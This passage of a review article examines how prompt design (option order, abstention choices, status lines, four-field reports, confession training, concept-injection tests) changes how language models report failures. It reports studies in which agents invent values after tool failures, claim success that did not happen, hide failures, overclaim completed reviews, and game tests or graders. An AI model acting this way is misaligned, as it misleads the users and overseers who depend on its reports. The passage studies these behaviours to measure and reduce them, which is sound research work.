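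Label order probably matters more in failure diagnosis than in exams that models find easy. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flip rates rose steeply as accuracy fell. High accuracy also limits flips, because every question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 98% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them, while a model that diagnoses 40% of failures correctly from six labels could flip on every failure.

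### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to ask each question several times, rotating the labels so that each one appears in every position. A tester can average the accuracy over the rotations, while an agent that needs one diagnosis can take a majority vote. With six causes and an abstention option, this would require seven calls, each with the full trace. In Hanna and Feng's tests, voting over four rotations raised accuracy on MMLU by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

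Rotating the order of the options does not remove clues in their wording. Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 picked the right option about half the time when the question was hidden, regardless of the option's position.

Combining results from different option orders can also make a wrong answer more consistent. Ok and colleagues tested a method that shows the options in one order and in reverse, then combines the probabilities. It stopped about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

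A correction that needs less computation estimates how much a model favours each letter and adjusts the answer probabilities accordingly. In the same tests, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between a model's best and worst positions for the right answer. A correction of this kind reduced that gap to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. It also needs the probability of every option, which *GYROval* notes is rarely provided by companies that sell access to models.

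Scoring each label separately removes the effect of label order. The model sees one candidate cause at a time and rates it from 0 to 100, and the highest-rated cause becomes its diagnosis. However, the model cannot compare the options. When Hanna and Feng tried this method on MMLU, accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Qwen and 3.2 for Llama, and rose by about one point for the other two models. About a fifth of Qwen's and Llama's results depended on how the researchers broke ties.

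Scoring each label separately works poorly for failure labels. A vague label such as "misread the request" may get a high rating when no better explanation is shown beside it, and "none of these" makes no sense without the other labels. On 78 questions with options that refer to other options, such as "all of the above", separate scoring reduced four models' accuracy by 12 to 23 points.

A tester can also remove the letters and have the model repeat the text of its chosen label. Hanna and Feng report that Zheng and colleagues found less bias with this approach but usually lower accuracy. The options also still appear in some order. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. Writing questions is a different task from choosing an answer, but the result suggests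 that removing letters can strengthen a preference for the first position.

### What an abstention option changes

Models guess less when they can abstain. With "cannot be determined" last in the list, Qwen named no causes for the grasp failures and scored 0%. When Pathak and Krishna required an answer, Qwen scored 31%, which was still below the majority-class baseline, so the increase is not evidence of diagnostic ability.

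A model may also choose "cannot be determined" for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions. Three models then abstained on 34.5% of questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with random, unrelated words had a similar effect, so much of the abstention seems to have come from having a third choice. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference. The effect may therefore be greatest when the question originally has two answers, as in a status field.

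Moving the option can change individual answers without much change in the overall abstention rate. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated an "unknown" option through three positions in questions about social bias. The model abstained on 92.6% of questions when the option was first and on about 95% when it was second or third. But on 7.8% of questions, changing only the option's position changed whether the model abstained. Checking only the totals would miss most of these changes, because many cancel out.

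The wording of a fallback option can also matter. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered maths questions in which every numerical option was wrong. It correctly chose the last of five options 32% of the time when that option was "None of the above", and 17% of the time when it was "Something else". With eleven options, the wording made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

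Asking for a confidence rating may not solve the problem. Qwen gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 on every grasp failure in the robot study. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, including when its answer was "cannot be determined".

### Taking the true cause off the list

To test whether a model will reject a list that lacks the correct label, a tester can delete that label and add "none of these" as an option. If the model picked the correct label from the full list but now picks a wrong one, it may have been choosing the best label available without checking whether it was right.

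Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran this test on 1,118 maths questions with ten options each. They removed the right answer, told models to abstain if no option was valid, and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in every run with the full list:

| Model | Accuracy with the full list | Abstained after removal | Chose a wrong option on questions it had solved |
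|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash were almost equally accurate with the full list, but on questions it had solved, Claude chose wrong options about twice as often as Gemini. The size of the penalty made little difference. The instructions mattered more. When they mentioned the penalty but not that every option might be wrong, Gemini's rate of choosing wrong options on questions it had solved rose from 9.1% to 31.2%.

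This test is easier in maths because a model can calculate an answer and check whether it is among the options. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had solved, compared with 13% in maths. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options.

Models reject the listed answers more often when "none of these" is one of the options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the answers to two-fifths of a set of questions about long passages. When only the instructions allowed "none", Qwen3-8B chose an answer other than "none" for 97.5% of the unanswerable questions. When "none of these" appeared among the options, that rate fell to 45.7%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it fell from 12.0% to 10.3%.

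The printed option also led models to reject lists that contained the correct answer. Qwen3-8B chose it on 18.9% of the questions whose answer was listed, but never wrongly declined in another version, which pooled the options of five questions and mentioned "none" only in the instructions. Ten of the eleven models wrongly declined more often with the printed option than in the pooled version. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so these rates may not apply to models that reason at length.

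"None of these" should be the right answer to some questions. *LANTERN* (2026) found that replacing a wrong option with it slightly raised most models' accuracy on nearly all its benchmarks, perhaps because it was easy to ignore. Replacing the right option with it lowered accuracy more than any other change to the options.

These studies used exam-style questions, but the method also works for failures. In the bank example, a tester could delete "received corrupted data from a tool" and keep the other five causes. "None of these" would then be correct. "Cannot be determined" would not, because the trace still contains the unreadable balance. To make that answer correct, the tester would have to restore the label and remove the evidence:

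| Label list | Trace | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | The true cause |
| True cause removed | Complete | "None of these" |
| Complete | Decisive evidence removed | "Cannot be determined" |

Failure labels overlap more than numerical answers do, so a person should check that none of the remaining labels fits. For example, if the list also contained "invention of new information", that label would still be a defensible diagnosis of the bank failure. The test also needs all three kinds of case, because a model that always answered "none of these" would get every case in the second row right.

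### Three numbers that belong together

Once a model can abstain, a single accuracy figure can hide very different behaviour. Suppose three models each diagnose the same 100 failures, all of which have a cause that is on the list and recoverable from the trace:

| Model | Diagnoses given | Correct | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
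| Q | 50 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

P and Q have the same overall accuracy, but P gives 60 wrong diagnoses and Q gives 10. R is never wrong when it answers, but it explains only five failures. The answer rate alone would rank P first, because P never abstains. Overall accuracy is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on answered cases. Readers could calculate any one of these three numbers from the other two, but reporting all three saves them the work.

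Removing the abstention option would raise Q's overall accuracy without making it any better at diagnosis. If Q guessed at random among six causes on the 50 failures it had declined to diagnose, it would get about eight right, and its overall accuracy would rise to 48%.

The practical difference between P and Q depends on the penalty for a mistake. For Pathak and Krishna's robot, the penalty is 1 unit for a correct repair, 11 for a wrong repair followed by the right one, and 3 for asking a person. If every abstention led to a question and the person always knew the cause, the total penalty for the 100 failures would be 700 units with P and 350 with Q.

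The paper's own results show why accuracy when answering can mislead. Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 each diagnosed two of 36 detection failures correctly, an overall accuracy of 5.6%. Qwen named a cause for eight failures, so its accuracy when answering was 25%, the same as blind guessing among four causes. Cosmos-Reason2 named a cause for only two, so its accuracy when answering was 100%.

Testers should not count unreadable replies as abstentions when they calculate the answer rate. In Kim and Jung's study, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained in 89% of its usable replies after the right answer was removed, but only 77% of its replies were usable. All three numbers depend on the layout of the list. Moving "cannot be determined" to the start raised Qwen's answer rate on detection failures from 22% to 100%. Testers should therefore average results over several positions of the option and publish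 its exact wording.

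## When the prompt names failure as a possible answer

Even a prompt that lists no causes can help a model report a failure. A status field may be enough because, like an abstention option, it gives the model an acceptable alternative to answering. The effect can be very large, but the two main studies tested only failures, so they cannot show whether the models became better at recognising a failure or just more likely to declare one, even when none had occurred.

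### A status line before the answer

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Arham Sethi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values in fictional company systems, such as a bank balance or a stock level. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each response for two kinds of misreporting: giving a value that the tool result did not support, and declining for an invented reason, such as a policy that did not exist.

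The main results cover 688 tasks in which the requested value was something the tool claimed to provide. The basic prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With that prompt, it misreported 14.10% of the failures, and the rate depended heavily on what the tool sent back:

| What the tool returned | Status shown | Misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | error | 0.0% |
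| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Text that stopped before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The model was honest whenever the tool reported a failure, but it went wrong when it had to work out from the content that a result marked "ok" was useless.

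Some of these misreports would do more harm than others. The judge counted both "The current balance is #Zx!!" and an invented dollar figure as fabrications, though a customer would probably notice the garbled balance and believe the invented one. The published rates combine the two kinds, so the 45.3% may include many responses that just repeated "[REDACTED]".

The researchers then added an instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer. Misreporting fell to 0.87%, or 6 responses out of 688. Two instructions to verify the tool result were less effective. Misreporting was 4.51% when one replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and 6.54% when the other was added alongside it.

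The status line also helped, but less, with the standard prompts of three software frameworks for building agents. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. None of the nine frameworks Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

### The named state or the list of failures?

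Sethi and colleagues attribute the effect to the named failure state. All three added instructions require the model to check the tool result, but only the status line includes a failure state that the model can write instead of an answer.

However, the same instruction also tells the model to write FAILED for errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. These match six of the eight kinds of failure in the benchmark. A model given the phrase "redacted placeholder" has little to infer when the tool returns "[REDACTED]". This would be cueing by category, much as a checklist of side effects prompts patients to report headaches. The paper prints only the winning instruction in full, so readers cannot check whether the two verification instructions contained a similar list.

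The results allow a partial test, because the list leaves out outdated values and cut-off text. These two kinds of failure accounted for 19 of the 97 misreports with the basic prompt. The status line corrected 92 of the 97 and introduced one new error. Even if all five uncorrected cases were of these two kinds, the status line corrected 14 of the 19 that the list didn't cover. Matching categories therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the model was also instructed to write FAILED whenever the tool returns no usable value, and reading the list may have made it more likely to flag problems in tool results generally.

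Older evidence on lists of this kind is mixed. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) showed five models 300 wrong and 300 correct calculator results and asked whether to accept each one. One prompt warned that the tool could be wrong, and another gave a checklist based on the errors the researchers had introduced, such as a wrong sign or a wrong last digit. When the models answered without reasoning first, four of the five were less accurate with the checklist than with the general warning. But when judging whether a simulated household robot's next action would work, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an F1 score (out of 100) of 63 with a checklist, 55 with a warning and 49 with neither. Naming the possible errors may help more when they are varied and hard to think of.

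An ablation, which removes one part of a treatment at a time, could separate the two explanations. Every prompt below would include the same instruction to check that the tool result is usable. The test would use the six kinds of failure that return an "ok" status, since the model already reported the others honestly.

| Prompt | Status line | Kinds of failure listed |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | No | None |
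| Status only | Yes | None |
| List only | No | All six |
| Status and full list | Yes | All six |
| Status and half list | Yes | Three |
| Status and other half | Yes | The other three |

If any improvement comes from the named state, "status only" should do about as well as "status and full list", and "list only" should add little to "check only". If it comes from the categories, "list only" should come close to "status and full list". The half lists test cueing most directly, because each kind of failure appears on only one of them. If cueing explains the improvement, misreporting should fall mainly for the three kinds listed in the prompt.

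Two further prompts would be useful. One would require an irrelevant line before the answer, such as the tool's name, to test whether writing any line about the tool makes the model look at the result again. The other would put the status line after the answer, when it can no longer change what the model answers.

### A report with four fields

A failure can go unreported even when the tool announces it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models a user's request and the record of a tool call that had already failed. For example, a test program might have crashed, so the model had no grounds for telling the user that the tests had passed. There were 100 such tasks. Each model answered every task twice under each of three prompts, and people labelled all 3,600 responses:

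| Prompt | Claimed a success that had not happened | Made up details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Instruction to be transparent | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four required fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The fields were STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION. The last column matters because a model could avoid every false claim by refusing to help. With these fields, the models nearly always offered something useful, such as asking the user to upload a missing file again.

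With the plain prompt, most of the false claims came from a few kinds of request. Among the first three models tested, the false-claim rate was 85.0% when the user insisted on a choice between given answers, and near zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or hinted at an expected answer. Most of the others came from tasks in which the user asked the model to conceal the failure. This fits Gemini's honest reports of announced failures, since nobody was pressing it for a particular kind of answer.

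The 85.0% result also supports the idea that naming failure as a possible answer matters. A user who demands "A or B" rules out "the tool failed" as an answer, and a STATUS field allows it again. The evidence is only suggestive, because the forced-choice tasks differed in content from the neutral ones.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, found a similar problem with rigid formats. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or irrelevant documents. When the models could not open a file, the share of responses that didn't report this ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Concealment was more common when the user required a strict output format, and a prompt meant to prevent it helped only a little. A structured format is therefore not enough by itself, and one with no place to report a failure can make reporting worse.

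Zhu and colleagues warn that their four fields changed the wording, rules and layout together, so they cannot tell which of these helped. A field called LIMITATION may be a strong hint that there is a limitation to report. The benefit of the fields over a plain instruction to be transparent also varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the instruction reduced false claims from 34.0% to 3.0%, so the fields had little left to improve. For Nemotron Super 3, the instruction reduced them only from 26.5% to 20.5%, while the fields reduced them to 2.0%.

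### Hits, false alarms and the response threshold

Every tool call in both benchmarks had failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a nearly perfect score.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, can separate better recognition of failures from a greater readiness to report them. A hit is a report of a failure that happened, and a false alarm is a report of one that didn't. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that the rates of hits and false alarms together distinguish an observer's sensitivity from their bias. Sensitivity is how well their reports separate real signals from noise. Bias depends on their response threshold, which is the amount of evidence they need before they say "yes".

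The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If a model reports failure equally often whether or not one occurred, d′ is 0. The threshold has its own measure, c, which *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas* defines as:

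c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to report, and a negative c means that they report readily.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 failed tool calls and 100 successful ones, first with a plain prompt and then with two different status fields. The numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
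| Status field X | 84 | 39 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Status field Y | 84 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Both fields raise the hit rate from 50% to 84%, so a test containing only failures would score them the same. Field X only lowers the model's threshold for reporting failure, so the model catches more real failures but also rejects 39 good results instead of 10. Field Y makes the reports more informative, since the extra hits come without extra false alarms.

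Sethi and colleagues' findings could hide a rise in the share of good results that the model rejects. Their status line increased the share of failures without a misreport from 85.9% to 99.1%, a shift of about 1.3 on the z scale. By the same arithmetic, if the line only lowered the threshold and the model had previously rejected 1% of good results, it would now reject about 15% of them.

An increase that large seems unlikely for simple lookups, because an ordinary balance looks nothing like "[REDACTED]". Other successful calls could cause more false alarms. For example, a search for overdue invoices may correctly return nothing, but under the instruction, the model should write FAILED for an empty result. Control cases should include valid results that look odd, such as an empty list, a balance of zero or a reading that is old but still current. If all the successful results are obviously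 fine, the test will underestimate the false-alarm rate.

The study also reports that at least 99.69% of responses marked FAILED contained an honest explanation. This figure does not measure false alarms either, because every call had failed and so a FAILED mark was always correct.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did include successful calls. Six models worked through multi-step tasks in which the researcher inserted one fault. The models treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool gave an explicit error, and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so the 58.8% alone would make their detection of wrong values look better than it was. By the formula, d′ is about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values.

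These figures depend on a judging model's reading of what the agents wrote. An agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counts as having missed it. So d′ describes a model's reports, which may be less informative than the reports it could have given.

Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each tool result was what they expected. This instruction changed neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate, whereas the verification instructions given to Gemini helped. The results may differ because Kraishan's agents had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer plan.

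In Sun and colleagues' calculator test, warnings affected the smaller models differently. These models mostly erred by trusting wrong results when they had no warning, but a warning led them to reject many correct results too. Command-R's accuracy was 62% without a warning and 64% with one, so the warning mainly changed the kind of mistake it made. If the test had included only wrong results, the warning would have looked much more successful.

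### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models more willing to report their own failures. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting that the answer did not follow an instruction does not reduce the answer's own reward.

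*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. If the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time and a false one only half the time, the model earns more by confessing truthfully than by trying to fool the grader as well.

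In one experiment, the model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The model's confessions became more accurate during training, even though a grader of the same quality scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly every violation.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Read literally, that is a share of all responses, so if the model had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. Most of the unconfessed cases involved real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty gives a model an incentive to report the mistakes it has noticed,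 but may not help it notice more of them.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, including for responses in which nothing had gone wrong. Training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour that had occurred, though results varied between tests. It made little difference when nothing had gone wrong. In signal detection terms, hits rose without many more false alarms, so a change in the threshold for confessing cannot alone explain the improvement.

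Someone still has to ask the model for a confession, and the message asking for it tells the model to go through its instructions one by one. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that this rigid structure may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

### What a model volunteers

A single model can look candid or evasive depending on how directly someone asks. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 records of an agent's work. In each, the agent had received results from a narrow search. It then started a broader one, which never returned anything. The user's question could be answered only from the broader search. Four versions of the request differed in what followed the record:

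| What was added to the request | Answers that mentioned the missing results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| A structured record of findings | 22% |
| A structured record with a section for unresolved items | 30% |
| "Be honest in your response." | 91% |

In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 records. All of those records had missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have got the same result. The figures in the table have better support because Rocchia also made a matching version of each record in which the broader search did return. A judging model found no false claims of missing data in the 400 answers to these versions. The request for honesty therefore seems to have produced many more true admissions without producing false ones.

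Most of these admissions were partial. The model usually mentioned the missing results but still answered from the old ones. According to the judge, it properly declined to answer no more than 8% of the time with any prompt.

The section for unresolved items, the closest thing here to a status field, helped surprisingly little. In 70% of cases, the model used it to declare that nothing remained open. It recorded the missing search only when its answer had also mentioned it. Giving a model a named place to report failure is therefore not always enough. Placement may explain part of the difference from Gemini, whose status line worked well and came before the answer, while this record came after it. The tests also used different models and different kinds of failure, and the record's instructions were long. Rocchia designed the record format, and this result does not favor it.

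Longer tasks better show what agents say in ordinary reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, then checked which files they had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It admitted this in 19.6% of those runs, falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%, and didn't mention the gap in the rest. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 3 of 78. The request asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so even these admissions were not wholly unprompted.

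The researchers built these tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small coding jobs, with 12 runs each, and most never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. In larger collections of work reports, overstatement can be subtler than a wholly false claim of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced "All changes are in place" when part of the task was unfinished.

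These results are a good argument for requiring deployed agents to include a status line. It adds almost no overhead, another program can read it, and users are better off with a prompted warning than with none. Developers first need to measure false alarms on working tools. They also need to check the status against the trace where possible, because the trace shows when a search never returned, whatever the model writes.

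The same line makes a prompt unsuitable for estimating how often a model would report failure by itself. Gemini's misreporting rate was 0.87% when the prompt asked for a status and 14.10% when it did not. A tester who wants both rates needs separate runs with and without the status field.

The volunteered rate may also differ between versions of a model that seem equally capable. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved 34.0% to 49.0% of the puzzles but admitted 25.7% to 90.3% of their failures. Inserting a message that the answer was wrong did not make their reporting more consistent. Writing the first few words of a failure report for them had a larger effect.

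## Noticing an internal change and naming it

In the tests described so far, the evidence of failure was in the trace, where any reader could find it. Introspection researchers use concept injection, which puts the evidence inside the model. They alter its internal activity, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model whether it detects anything and what the change was about. They know the right answer because they made the change. Many also score detection and identification separately, so their results show how a hint affects each.

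### How concept injection works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several of Anthropic's Claude models in five steps:

1. Record the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for bread.
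3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. While it reads that question and writes its answer, add the vector to its activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.

Control trials omit the last step, so the model reads exactly the same text in both cases.

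A judging model counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because the vector also pushes the tested model to talk about the concept. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought. It could have inferred the injection from the word it had just written.

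At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Success required both detecting the injection and identifying the concept, so a model that noticed every injection but always named the wrong concept would score zero.

The explanation in step 3 helped too. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers from injection trials gave any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept.

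### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and identification separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, at various layers and strengths:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
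| False alarms in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Qwen often detected an injection without correctly naming the concept. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple", followed by "dog" at 6.0%. Neither word was among the 821 concepts. When asked to "Name a word" with no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so it seems to have defaulted to that word when it couldn't identify the concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.

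The detection rates call for some caution. With only 30 control trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, so the 3.6% detection rate at its worst layer may reflect only false alarms. Injections also made Qwen agree to some absurd suggestions. At one of the better settings, it said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection.

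### One visible word

In the standard conversation, the model acknowledges the explanation with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the concept, so that the model appeared to have replied "Bread," and kept the injection and question the same. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points, from 22.7% to 34.1%. In both models, naming improved more than detection at every layer.

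This is direct evidence of cueing. The model, the injection and the question stayed the same, but showing the model one word led it to right answers it had not given without that word. The test showed no wrong options, so the gain could not have come from ruling them out or guessing among them, as some of it could in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

Neither model reported a thought when the word was visible but the researchers had injected nothing, so the word alone was not enough to prompt a report. But once a model had detected something, it may have named it by repeating the odd word in the conversation. A tester could check this by showing "Bread." while injecting "ocean" and counting any answer of "bread" as copying.

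Even the correct names that Qwen gave unaided may not have come from inspecting its internal state. The injected vector seems to have gradually pushed Qwen towards saying the word. When the injection stopped just before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections at the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in an answer than wrong ones such as "apple", after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, rather than about 12.

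Other work also separates detecting a change from naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection and naming in Gemma 3 27B to largely different parts of the model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that accept images and found that frequent detection did not guarantee reliable naming. Of the six, Gemma did best, naming the injected concept without a list on up to 38% of trials and reporting an injection in only three of 972 control trials.

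### Nine concepts on a list

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a vector representing a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the concept, so the model could rely only on what it had stored from the earlier text. The model chose from a numbered list of nine concepts, such as love, death and bread, which the researchers shuffled between trials.

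In a forum post about the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that they used a list because the model could not name concepts without one. Its free answers tended to be generic words, much like "apple". They connect their list with the "Bread." experiment because both show the model the right word.

The researchers scored the choices by mutual information, which measures how much the model's answers reveal about the injected concept. The score is zero if the answers are unrelated to the injections. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂(9), or 3.17 bits, reached when the answer always identifies the concept. The best result was 1.66 bits, which leaves 1.51 bits of uncertainty, about as much as in a choice among three equally likely concepts (2^1.51 is 2.8).

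Mutual information can be high even when accuracy is low. If a model always answered "fear" when researchers injected love and "love" when they injected fear, it would always be wrong, but its answers would still show which concept they had injected. The model tested was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread.

The figure of 1.66 bits overstates the model's performance for two reasons. It is the best result from 24 combinations of prompt wording and background text. With a prompt that described the injection accurately and no background text, the figure was 0.61 bits. The researchers also read the choice from layer 62 of 64, where the information was strongest. Much of that information disappeared in the last two layers, so the model's actual answers would have been worse.

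The difference between Qwen3-235B's 13.9% and an accuracy figure for this list would not be a valid measure of the format gap. The two studies used different models, only one continued the injection during the answer, and one counted words in the output while the other measured information inside the model.

### The same model with and without a list

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, come closer to a fair comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 8B both open and multiple-choice questions, using the same layer, strength and type of vector. The model detected and named the concept on 20.0% of open trials and chose it from ten options on 18.2%, where guessing would give 10%. At face value, the format gap is minus 1.8 points, so the list did not help.

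That conclusion would be premature. The open prompt explained the experiment, whereas the closed one said only that the model might be experiencing an injected thought and required a single-letter answer. Both scores come from the best of many settings, and the samples look tiny, since 18.2% is what two right answers out of 11 would give. Across all settings, the model chose correctly 2.3% of the time, far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

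The wrong options may also have affected the results. They came from a fixed set of nine words, so every list included "Apple". If the small Llama tends to produce that word, as the larger one does, the list would have caused some negative cueing.

In the study, Llama classified injections as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with an average accuracy of 18.3% over all settings, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its highest accuracy, 70%, came from a setting where the strength was always 9, which counts as "moderate". A model that usually answered "moderate" would do well there without detecting anything about the injection.

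*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* provides a better-matched comparison, which concerns confidence. In its game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should raise the team's score by passing those on. Eight of 11 models did so on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on factual questions with short answers.

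The science and factual questions differed in both subject and format, so the researchers removed the options from the science questions and wrote options for the factual ones. Success depended mostly on whether the questions had options. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when options were added, and removing the options made the science questions substantially harder to judge.

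Part of this difference came from the scoring, which rewarded lucky guesses when the options were visible. Some models also passed on too many questions, which hid whatever they knew about their own accuracy. The researchers then measured how well each decision to answer or pass matched whether the model had originally been right. By this measure, most models showed some self-knowledge in both formats and the differences between formats shrank, but the highest correlation was only 0.32.

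### Shuffled position labels

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models where a change had occurred instead of what it was about. The prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them, or nowhere, and the model had to answer with the label or "none". With digits as labels, the results were:

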